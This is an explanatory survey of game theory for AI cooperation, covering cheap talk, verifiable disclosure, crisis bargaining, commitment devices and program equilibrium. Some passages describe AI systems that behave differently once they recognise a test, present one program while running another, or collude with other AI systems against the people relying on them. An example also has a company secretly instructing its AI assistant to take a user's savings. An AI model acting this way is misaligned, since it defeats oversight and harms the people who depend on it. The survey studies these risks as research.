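The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the hunters would learn nothing from an agreement to hunt stag. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 otherwise, so she wants the other to believe her promise whether or not she means to keep it. The promise is therefore not self-signalling. It is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes her does best to keep it (9 instead of 8).

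Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that much depends on timing. A player who has already chosen to hunt rabbits will still promise to hunt stag, but one who promises before deciding may expect to be believed, and so have good reason to keep the promise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker wants the other player to believe the promise whether or not the speaker intends to keep it, and does better by breaking it whatever the other player does.

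| Situation | What the speaker says | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? | Does talk help in theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | "I will be at this restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No | No | No |
| Crisis bargaining | "I am determined to fight" | Does not apply to a claim about present facts | No, if a reluctant speaker gains by it too | No, if every kind of speaker wants to seem determined |

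### What people do

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Two players earned 90 pesetas each if both chose the stag and 70 each if both played safe. A player who chose the stag alone got between 0 and 50, depending on the version, while the partner got 80. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a written note stating their intended choice.

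Both players chose the stag in 16% of pairings without notes and 86% with them. Almost every note promised stag, and the senders kept 94% of those promises. When Charness made senders fix their choice before writing the note, both players chose the stag in only 38% of pairings. Some groups still cooperated almost every time and others almost never, so six groups are too few to say how much notes help when the choice comes first. But the drop from 86% supports Farrell's point about timing.

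Clark, Kay and Sefton found a weaker effect in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, where both players sent messages. Players promised to take the risky, cooperative action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. In a similar game where a speaker gained nothing from a false promise, they took it 77% of the time. This supports Aumann, because it suggests that listeners discount promises that a liar would also make. However, when Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send notes, both players cooperated in 84% of pairings. The difference might come from the second speaker, the use of written notes, or differences between the students in the two studies.

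In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Charness's notes achieved almost nothing. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one promise in ten, and both players cooperated in only 2% of pairings. Feeling bound by what they had written therefore does not fully explain why people kept their promises in the stag hunt. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with three different games, also found that how much talk improves results depends on the game.

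Richer conversation seems to achieve more. Charness cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, in which people who could talk in person contributed significantly more to a shared benefit, although each would have gained by holding back. In 1988 Isaac and Walker also found communication very effective when people decided how much to pay into a common fund. Charness suggests that talk might become more persuasive as it moves from computer signals to written notes, then voices, then face-to-face meetings.

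Farrell and Rabin explained such results by supposing that many people want to cooperate if the other person does. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. If guilt about cheating a cooperator outweighs the 2-point gain, the player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still prefers to defect against a defector. Guilt then partly replaces the fine *f*, without a court, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which talk can help.

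People get more out of non-binding talk than the simplest theory predicts, and a comparison with machines has to allow for this. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment in which people bargained with private information and could talk first. Together they gained more than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested bargainers, apparently because some of them told the truth when lying would have benefited them. It would take experiments on today's language models to learn how much they share this habit. Two AI systems that lied whenever it benefited them could not match that result by talking, so they would need a way to prove what they said.

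## Can AI systems prove what they know, and would they choose to?

When disclosures are verifiable, a party can stay silent or reveal only part of the truth, but it cannot disclose anything false. Under some conditions, the possibility of disclosure is enough for others to learn everything a party knows, including facts it would prefer to hide.

### Why silence gives the weak away

Suppose a used machine is worth $10, $20, $30 or $40 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. The seller knows the value and can prove it with a free test. The buyer pays the machine's average value, given what the buyer knows.

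If no seller used the test, every machine would sell for $25. The owner of a $40 machine would therefore test it and get $40. Buyers would then know that an untested machine was worth at most $30, and would pay $20 for it, so the owner of a $30 machine would test it too. The price of an untested machine would then fall to $15, and the owner of a $20 machine would do the same. In the end, buyers would correctly assume that any untested machine was worth $10.

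Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gave essentially the same argument for it. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He can conceal any of the data, but he can't misreport it. Milgrom proved that if the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very bad news, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Vague claims don't help the salesman, because a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard can conclude that the product barely meets it.

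Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### Who gains when war becomes avoidable

In the earlier example of private information, A makes one final demand to B, whose cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.30. A cannot tell a determined B from a reluctant one, so it demands 0.80 and ends up at war half the time.

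Now suppose B can prove its cost. A demands 0.55 from a B that proves it is determined. If B stays silent, A infers that it is reluctant and demands 0.80. Both kinds of B accept, so there is no war.

| | Average payoff without proof | Average payoff with proof |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| **Determined B** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Reluctant B** | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Once A knows how much war would hurt B, it demands as much as B will tolerate, so A gets the whole benefit of avoiding war. This leaves a determined B no better off than war would. B therefore gains nothing by proving how much war would hurt it, and if it doesn't prove this, the war still happens.

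A could give B a reason to disclose by promising to demand only 0.50 if B proves its determination. A would still do better than the 0.40 it gets from fighting. But after seeing the proof, A would prefer to demand 0.55, so B will believe the promise only if it is binding. B would also have a reason to disclose if A had less bargaining power and the two sides usually shared the savings from peace.

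The ability to prove its cost can even harm B. Suppose the chance that B is reluctant is only 0.3. Without proof, A safely demands 0.55, so there is no war and even a reluctant B gets 0.45. If a determined B would prove its cost, A can safely demand 0.80 from a B that stays silent, and a reluctant B gets only 0.20. Disclosure prevents no wars in this case and only moves part of the prize from B to A.

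*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a general class of such situations, in which the informed party would rather the other side stayed uninformed. In some equilibria, the informed party does worse than it would with no evidence to disclose.

### When only some parties can prove their strength

Disclosure can also cause wars if it is only sometimes possible. Suppose again that B is reluctant with probability 0.3, but only half of determined Bs can prove their cost, and all of those do. Out of 100 cases, 35 determined Bs prove their cost, 35 cannot, and 30 Bs are reluctant. A silent B is now reluctant with probability 30/65, or about 0.46. This is above the 0.375 at which A starts to gamble, so A demands 0.80 from every silent B, and the 35 determined Bs without proof fight. If no B could prove anything, or if every B could, there would be no war.

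Clifton and colleagues warned more generally that even if perfect disclosure and commitment would remove these causes of conflict, small improvements in either could make it worse. AI systems from different developers could easily differ in how much they can prove about themselves, at least for a while.

Unravelling can also stop early because disclosure is expensive. If the test in the machine example cost $12, the owner of a $40 machine would still use it, since the $28 left after paying for it is more than the $25 from staying silent. But the owner of a $30 machine would be left with only $18, less than the $20 from staying silent. The three less valuable kinds would therefore all sell untested for $20.

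Another limit is how much the other side can take in. Milgrom studied a version of his model in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. This sceptical buyer isn't fooled, but still misses information that would have affected the purchase. An inspector who had time to examine only a small part of a large AI system would face a similar problem if the system chose which part to show.

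### When proof exposes a weakness

Even when proof is perfectly reliable and takes no resources to produce, a side may choose not to give it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that can prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

The same thing can happen to B. Suppose B has a weak point in one of two places, and A can launch a surprise attack on either place whether or not there is a war. If A attacks the right place, it gains 0.05 and B loses 0.20, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.10. A would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it attacks neither.

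If a determined B admits inspectors, A demands only 0.55 but then attacks the weak point, leaving B with 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, which gives it 0.45. A therefore learns nothing and demands 0.80, as it did when B had no way to prove its cost. Japan had a similar problem with Russia in 1904.

Clifton and colleagues pointed out that the usual unravelling argument works again if a country can prove its strength without revealing its weakness, but that limiting a disclosure in this way may be difficult. It could be especially difficult for software, because a rival that reads a program's code to learn how it would fight may also learn how to attack it.

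### Disclosure with conditions attached

B would gladly admit inspectors if A first gave up the option of attacking the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton designed a game in which players can make their disclosures depend on such commitments:

1. Each player learns its own private information, called its type. The players agree on how likely each type was beforehand.
2. Each player submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, without knowing which devices the others will submit. The device determines what the player will do and to whom it will disclose its type, depending on the other devices.
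3. The devices respond to one another, and each player's type becomes known to whichever players its device has approved. A player can withhold its type but cannot fake it.
4. The devices carry out their players' actions. They can all observe the same random signal, such as a public coin toss, which allows them to agree on lotteries.

In the equilibrium that Di Giovanni and Clifton constructed, each device discloses its player's type and carries out an agreed settlement if all the other devices are the expected ones. If one player submits a different device, the other devices share their players' types with each other, disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

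For example, A and B could use devices that make A demand 0.52 from a determined B and 0.75 from a reluctant one, without exploiting the weak point. A then gets 0.635 on average instead of 0.60. A determined B gets 0.48 instead of 0.45, and a reluctant B gets 0.25 instead of 0.20. If B submits a different device, A learns nothing about B and demands 0.80, so B gains nothing by deviating. If A submits a different device, B reveals nothing and fights, which leaves A with 0.40.

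Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that an outcome can be an equilibrium of their game if it is feasible and gives every type of every player at least a certain minimum. The minimum is what that type could secure for itself if the other players pooled their information, hid it from that player and tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Every Pareto-efficient outcome that meets these conditions can therefore be an equilibrium. They also proved the converse, that every equilibrium of the game meets these conditions.

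Without proof, the settlement in the example would fail, because a reluctant B would claim to be determined and get 0.48 instead of 0.25. In 2013 Françoise Forges studied a similar game in which players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types. Her equilibria had to be ones in which nobody would gain by lying about their type, a restriction that conditional disclosure removes.

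A state that offers to reveal a hidden weapon in return for a larger share tells its rival that there is a weapon to look for. Di Giovanni and Clifton's equilibrium avoids this problem because a player submits the same device whatever its type, so the rival learns nothing from the device itself.

However, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and the same game has many wasteful ones. In the example, even certain war is an equilibrium, since it gives each side at least its minimum. The players also have to choose devices designed for the same settlement. If A's device were designed for one efficient division and B's for another, each would trigger punishment as if the other side had cheated.

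A device that cooperates only with the exact devices it expects is also fragile, so Di Giovanni and Clifton designed a more flexible program. It simulates the other players' programs to check whether they would disclose their types and keep to the settlement. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without completing its checks. A player can exploit this by deviating, but if the chance is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

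Even if an agent really runs the code it has shown, a rival that reads the code might immediately see the agent's private information without revealing anything in return. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggested keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information. They also suggested putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where the copies could inspect one another completely. The copies would report only what the commitment devices had decided, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

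They acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the abilities their theorem requires. Separately trained neural networks might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar concern, that revealing commitments or source code may be impractical.

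### What a mediator can do without proof

Without proof, a well-designed negotiation might still prevent war, but a famous result about trade is discouraging. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. They showed that if the two can't be sure a sale would benefit both of them, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

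War is a more hopeful case, because both sides know that some settlement would be better for both than fighting. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked whether any negotiating procedure could guarantee peace if either side could go to war at any time, even after seeing the proposed terms. To cover every procedure, they used the revelation principle, which shows that the outcome of any negotiation could also come from a procedure in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such procedure guarantees peace, no negotiation can.

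They found that peace is possible when the costs of fighting are the only secret. In the original example, a mediator could propose an equal split. A would get 0.50 instead of 0.40 from war, and B would get 0.50 instead of either 0.45 or 0.20, so both would accept without having to prove anything. But A expects 0.60 from making its own final demand, so the mediator could help only if A first gave up the power to make that demand.

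Fey and Ramsay proved that when determination cannot be verified, more determined states do better on average only if the procedure sometimes leads to war. Without that risk, nothing would deter reluctant states from copying their behaviour to get better terms. Proof of determination removes this limit, which is why the conditional settlement could give a determined B 0.48 and a reluctant B 0.25 without any fighting.

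Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. Sides of equal strength are equally likely to win, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

A strong side expects to win with probability (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65. Fighting would take 0.1 from it, so it needs an average share of at least 0.55 to stay at peace. A peaceful procedure has to give a weak side the same average share as a strong one, or the weak side would pretend to be strong. Each side, weak or strong, must therefore get at least 0.55 on average. Together they need 1.1, more than the whole prize, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If fighting took 0.15 from each side, an equal split would be just enough to keep the peace.

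An outside power could make up the missing 0.1 with a subsidy, but Fey and Ramsay noted that in some disputes the subsidy would have to be almost as large as the prize. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008) proved that it doesn't help for a mediator to take part of the settlement from anyone who claims to be strong. This penalty would give the weak less reason to lie, but the strong would still need their 0.55, and there would be less of the prize left to give them.

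Proof of strength would solve the problem in this example. Two strong sides would learn that they were evenly matched, so each would expect only 0.4 from war and could accept half the prize. A strong side and a weak one could settle on 0.8 and 0.2, since war would give them 0.7 and 0.1.

Proof therefore matters most for strength, and some kinds of strength may be fairly easy to prove. Inspectors could count computer chips or power stations more easily than measure how much an AI system cares about winning. Clifton and colleagues noted that even a system with an explicit utility function might struggle to prove how much it values conflict compared with peace. A fixed split can work without that information. Strength may be hardest to prove when it depends on a secret, such as knowledge of a flaw in a rival's software, because the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

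### Why disclosure might come too late

Clifton and colleagues thought AGIs might be much better than people at proving things about themselves, for instance by giving rivals copies of themselves to inspect. But they gave three reasons why AGIs might still disclose too little to avoid war.

Competitive pressure is one reason AI systems might not make themselves transparent. Early AGIs might be opaque to one another but able to redesign themselves, or build successors, so that rivals could understand them. If this was slow and difficult, a system that worked on becoming transparent could fall dangerously far behind one that worked on becoming more powerful. Two rivals might each refuse to go first, even if both would prefer a world in which both were transparent.

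AI systems might also become able to do damage before they can reliably disclose what they know. An early system might be capable of starting a destructive conflict but unable to design a transparent successor, examine an opponent's internal workings or predict its own future disputes. It would then have little advantage over humans in solving these problems. Clifton and colleagues raised this possibility without forecasting it. It seems plausible because an attacker may need to find only one flaw in an opponent, while proving how willing a system is to fight could require explaining how the whole system makes decisions.

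The last reason is that computation has limits. A complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that nobody could summarise them. A rival could learn how willing the system was only by running simulations that need a lot of computation, and might still doubt that it had received the real system to simulate. Clifton and colleagues had in mind whole civilisations of AGIs in the far future. Greater intelligence might not solve this, because systems that became better at inspecting others could also become harder to inspect. Rivals could still use a fixed split, which doesn't depend on how willing either side is to fight, but only if they agreed on who would be likely to win.

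## Can agents that read each other's code trust each other?

Agents can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma just by proving facts to each other, and a fine for defecting works only if a court can collect it. Software agents might not need a court, because other programs can read the code that will make a decision before it runs.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turns this idea into a game. Instead of choosing an action directly, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action for its owner. The players then get the usual payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by being the only one to submit a different program.

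### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1, so Column does better by submitting the same program as Row.

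In the ordinary game, Column can switch from cooperating to defecting without affecting what Row does. When the players act through programs that read each other's code, Column has to change its program to change its action, and Row's program reacts to the change. Two selfish players who meet only once can therefore cooperate, even without fines or other changes to the payoffs.

People use similar arrangements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who each hire either a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. If the lawyers know each other's type, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible ones, because a spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would face an aggressive opponent. The only advantage software might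 have is that a rival can check a program's text more exactly than a lawyer's character.

The exact-copy program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a programmer could break the cooperation by adding a comment, a note to human readers that doesn't change what the program does. Two developers who coded the same idea separately would each get 1 instead of 3. The players therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand. Ordinary talk could help, since a player who expects the other to submit a particular text does best to submit it too. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about a buyer and a seller who each pick one contract from a large pile. They are unlikely to sign the same one unless they can discuss it first.

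### What else such programs can enforce

Tennenholtz also worked out which outcomes such programs could sustain in other games. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The original folk theorems were about repeated games, in which players can punish each other later, but Tennenholtz's applies to games played only once.

An outcome can be a program equilibrium if it meets two conditions, and no other outcome can:

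- The players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like.
- It gives every player at least its threat point, which is the most that player could get if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible.

The programs that sustain such an outcome take the agreed actions if all the texts match. If one player submits a different text, the others' programs punish that player.

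In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1, because a player facing a defector can defect too. Mutual cooperation meets the conditions, but so do many other outcomes. Suppose the agreed programs make Column always cooperate and Row cooperate half the time. Row gets (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 5) = 4 on average and Column gets 1.5. Column still accepts, because it would get at most 1 with any other program.

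Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. If Row's program ignores Column's text and always defects, Column can do no better than submit a program that also always defects. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The players still have to choose among many equilibria, and that choice can lead to conflict.

Requiring players to choose independently matters when they dispute something that only one of them can have. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight or give up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give up, each gets 0. If they choose independently and are equally likely to fight, they do best by each fighting with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3.125. If they could toss one coin to decide who gives up, each would average 5.

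Kalai and colleagues showed that two players can reach every outcome of this kind if their devices include a joint lottery. Suppose each player secretly writes down 1 or 2. The first player wins if the numbers match, and the second wins if they differ. A player who picks at random guarantees a fair result, whatever the other player writes. The ten-sided die in Dai's example did not provide this. The programs carry out the result, so the loser cannot attack afterwards.

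The theorem also allows either player to play the original game without committing, in which case the other player's device cannot see which action they chose. The same method works for larger groups if the punishing players can coordinate their actions.

Some conditional promises contradict each other, and others leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be lower than the other. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their promises don't determine which. Kalai and colleagues avoided these problems by making each player's commitment device respond to the other device rather than to its action. Tennenholtz avoided them by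 having programs compare texts and by banning loops, so that every program finishes.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A more robust program would ignore comments in the code and respond to what the other program will do. But if both programs work this way, each seems to need the other's choice before it can make its own.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues used mathematical logic to solve this problem. Their program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. They assumed unlimited time to search, which no real computer has, but later work extended the method to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of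 Cooperation".

Nobody can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate, so its owner never gets the 0 that goes to a lone cooperator.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, provided that they can search for long enough proofs. This is not obvious, because each copy will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will. It looks like the problem of the two generals, who could never exchange enough confirmations. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

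The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". It follows from the code that if this statement had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

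The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose the sentence has a proof. By checking that proof, one can also prove that the sentence has one. Together with the sentence itself, this proves that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs are searching for a proof of cooperation, so they find this one and cooperate.
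3. Steps 1 and 2 have shown that if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what the sentence says, so these steps prove the sentence.
4. The sentence therefore does have a proof, and by steps 1 and 2 both programs cooperate.

Unlike the generals, the programs don't need an endless series of confirmations, because one proof of fixed length covers both of them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short version of the derivation and notes that the conclusion again depends on the proof system being sound.

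DUPOC can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it, even ones in a different programming language, but only if it can prove that they will cooperate. If a program would cooperate but its code is too tangled to analyse, DUPOC defects against it. Critch and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it rewards developers for writing programs that others can check.

The same logic can produce mutual defection. CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects only if it proves that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. If there were a short proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggested that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first change from rules like CUPOD's to rules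 like DUPOC's. They also guessed that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved this for a specific proof system.

These programs are simple to write but take a lot of computation to run. If a program searches for a proof by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that it could try the most promising proofs first. Two copies of DUPOC that began with the known proof of their own cooperation would finish in a fraction of a second. This ordering works best when developers know in advance roughly what kind of program theirs will meet. Running the searches would have taken too much computation for Duclaux and colleagues, so they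 worked out mathematically what the programs would do. AI systems wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and supporting theory.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. Di Giovanni and Clifton's flexible program does this, and it avoids endless simulation by sometimes cooperating before finishing its checks. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) used the same idea earlier in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its program cooperates with a small probability, ε, without checking anything. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

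When two copies of the program meet, each may simulate the other, which may start a further simulation, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without checking. The program simulating it copies that move, and so does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. If each run has a probability ε of 0.1 of cooperating without checking, the chain contains ten runs on average.

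A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates without checking, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. On average it gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the defector averages 1.4.

Defecting occasionally can get a program more than always defecting. If ε is 0.4, a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. With these payoffs, ε must be 1/3 or less to ensure that no rate of defection does better than always cooperating. A smaller ε gives more protection but makes the chain of simulations longer.

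Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this design is difficult to extend to three or more players. A program with two opponents has to simulate both, and each simulation may start two more. If ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth round alone would contain more than 350 runs, and the process may never end.

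Each program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but then it might not know whom to punish. Suppose program A simulates program B and sees B defect. B may be cheating, or it may have simulated program C and be punishing C for defecting. In the second case, B is the wrong player to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of simulation to run, and each simulated program gets a shortened copy, so the simulations must end. Each program can also detect who defected first. These programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its threat point. Programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem without a shared list.

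### When checking is expensive

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In the paper's main example, Alice is thinking of letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split equally. But the company could secretly instruct the AI to defect and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and refuses, so neither gains anything.

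The company then shares enough of its code for Alice to test the AI, which costs her $7,000. The company would always defect if she never paid for the test, but if she always paid, it would never defect and she would be wasting her money. In the cooperative equilibrium, she tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

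If the test cost only $1,000, the company would defect just 1% of the time, even though Alice would still use the test five times out of six. However, the original outcome remains an equilibrium at either price, because Alice does best to refuse without paying for a test if the company is very likely to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can make both sides better off in a wide class of games where the only obstacle is distrust of the player being simulated. In other games, the simulated player may commit to a tough action, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way, which leaves the simulator worse off than if it couldn't look. Simulation can also hurt both players if cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, which is similar to the problem of the inspectors who discover a country's weak point.

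### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents will rarely have complete access to each other. One company might let another send questions to its AI system without revealing its code, or two systems might know only that they come from the same developer.

Duclaux and colleagues' model replaces the other program's text with a set of probabilities. For example, a program may be given a 70% chance that it faces a program it would cooperate with and a 30% chance that it faces one it would not. Each program also has a caution level, the probability it requires before it cooperates. In this example, it would cooperate at a caution level of 60% and defect at 80%. A version of DUPOC that acts on such information is no longer safe from exploitation, because the opponent may be one of the unlikely programs.

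They proved that partial information has no effect on the possible outcomes if both players can deviate undetectably. This means that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could then swap a cooperative program for an identical-looking one that defects, and the opponent would still cooperate. Both players have this option, so the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't choose their programs at random.)

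Seeing part of a program protects a rival only if that part is tied to what the program will do. A rival that could read everything except the line that makes the final decision would still have no protection. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing has the same weakness, because a developer whose rival sees only how its system behaves in certain tests can change how the system behaves everywhere else. Tests deter cheating only if the system cannot tell them apart from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues had to make a similar assumption, that the AI either doesn't know it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

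Agents might also cooperate just because they are similar. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Oesterheld and others in which each program sees only a number measuring how different the two programs are. Suppose both programs cooperate if this number is below 0.1 and otherwise defect. A player who switched to a program that always defects would lose the other's cooperation, as long as the switch raised the number above 0.1. Neither program has to understand the other, which could suit AI systems descended from the same model. But if a player can turn a cooperator into a defector by changing a few lines, and the number rises only to 0.02, the other program can't detect the change and cooperation collapses.

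To see how transparent agents must be to cooperate, Duclaux and colleagues studied eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and one that always defects. The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. They first let every program identify its opponent exactly. In some equilibria both sides always cooperated, in others both always defected, and in one they both cooperated 61% of the time. DUPOC appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

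They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When they repeated this with other collections of programs, the lowest rate was 97.5%.

Next, they reduced transparency. They measured it as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removed. Cooperation became possible only above a sharp threshold. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about how programs behaved and 0.07 for information about how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

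We can infer little from these thresholds about how transparent real AI systems would need to be. The players could choose only from a short list of programs that everyone knew, so nobody could write a new one designed to look cooperative and then defect. Some of the outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues were mainly concerned that AI systems meant to check one another might collude against the people relying on them, and they did not regard cooperation as good in itself.

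### From toy programs to real systems

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose weights can't be read the way a short program can. A developer could publish every weight and still leave others unable to predict how the network would act in a new negotiation. Cooper and colleagues warned that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Duclaux and colleagues saw a large gap between their toy programs and language models, and hoped that research into how networks work internally would narrow it.

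Simulation is more promising because a rival can run a network without understanding it. But the rival needs a copy of the weights, which it could also use to build its own system or to search for weaknesses. The rival also has to reproduce every input the network will have when it makes the real decision. If the network's owner can send it a secret instruction at the last moment, an earlier simulation may predict the wrong action.

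A developer might avoid some of these difficulties by having a short program make the decision instead of the network, and showing only that program to the rival. Language models can already write such programs in experiments. The rival could read the program and perhaps prove things about it. This is easiest when the program needs only simple facts, such as whether a payment has arrived. A program that has to judge whether the other side is secretly preparing an attack may still need a network.

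An agent that reads or simulates a rival's code also has to know that the same code will make the rival's decision. Tennenholtz's game guarantees this because one computer receives both programs and runs them. Two AI systems on their owners' own machines have no such computer, so a developer could show its rival a copy of DUPOC and then run a program that always defects. Unless the rival can verify that the code it was shown is the code being run, it can't detect the switch, and the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

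Trusted hardware could help a distant rival check that a machine has loaded the code the rival inspected. Some processors can calculate a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer, and the rival compares it with the inspected code. But security researchers have managed to extract secrets from such processors, and a government or company with physical control of the machine could try the same. The rival also has to trust the manufacturer. A genuine signature shows only that the processor loaded certain code, and the owner might still be able to overrule that code and control the weapons or money in dispute.

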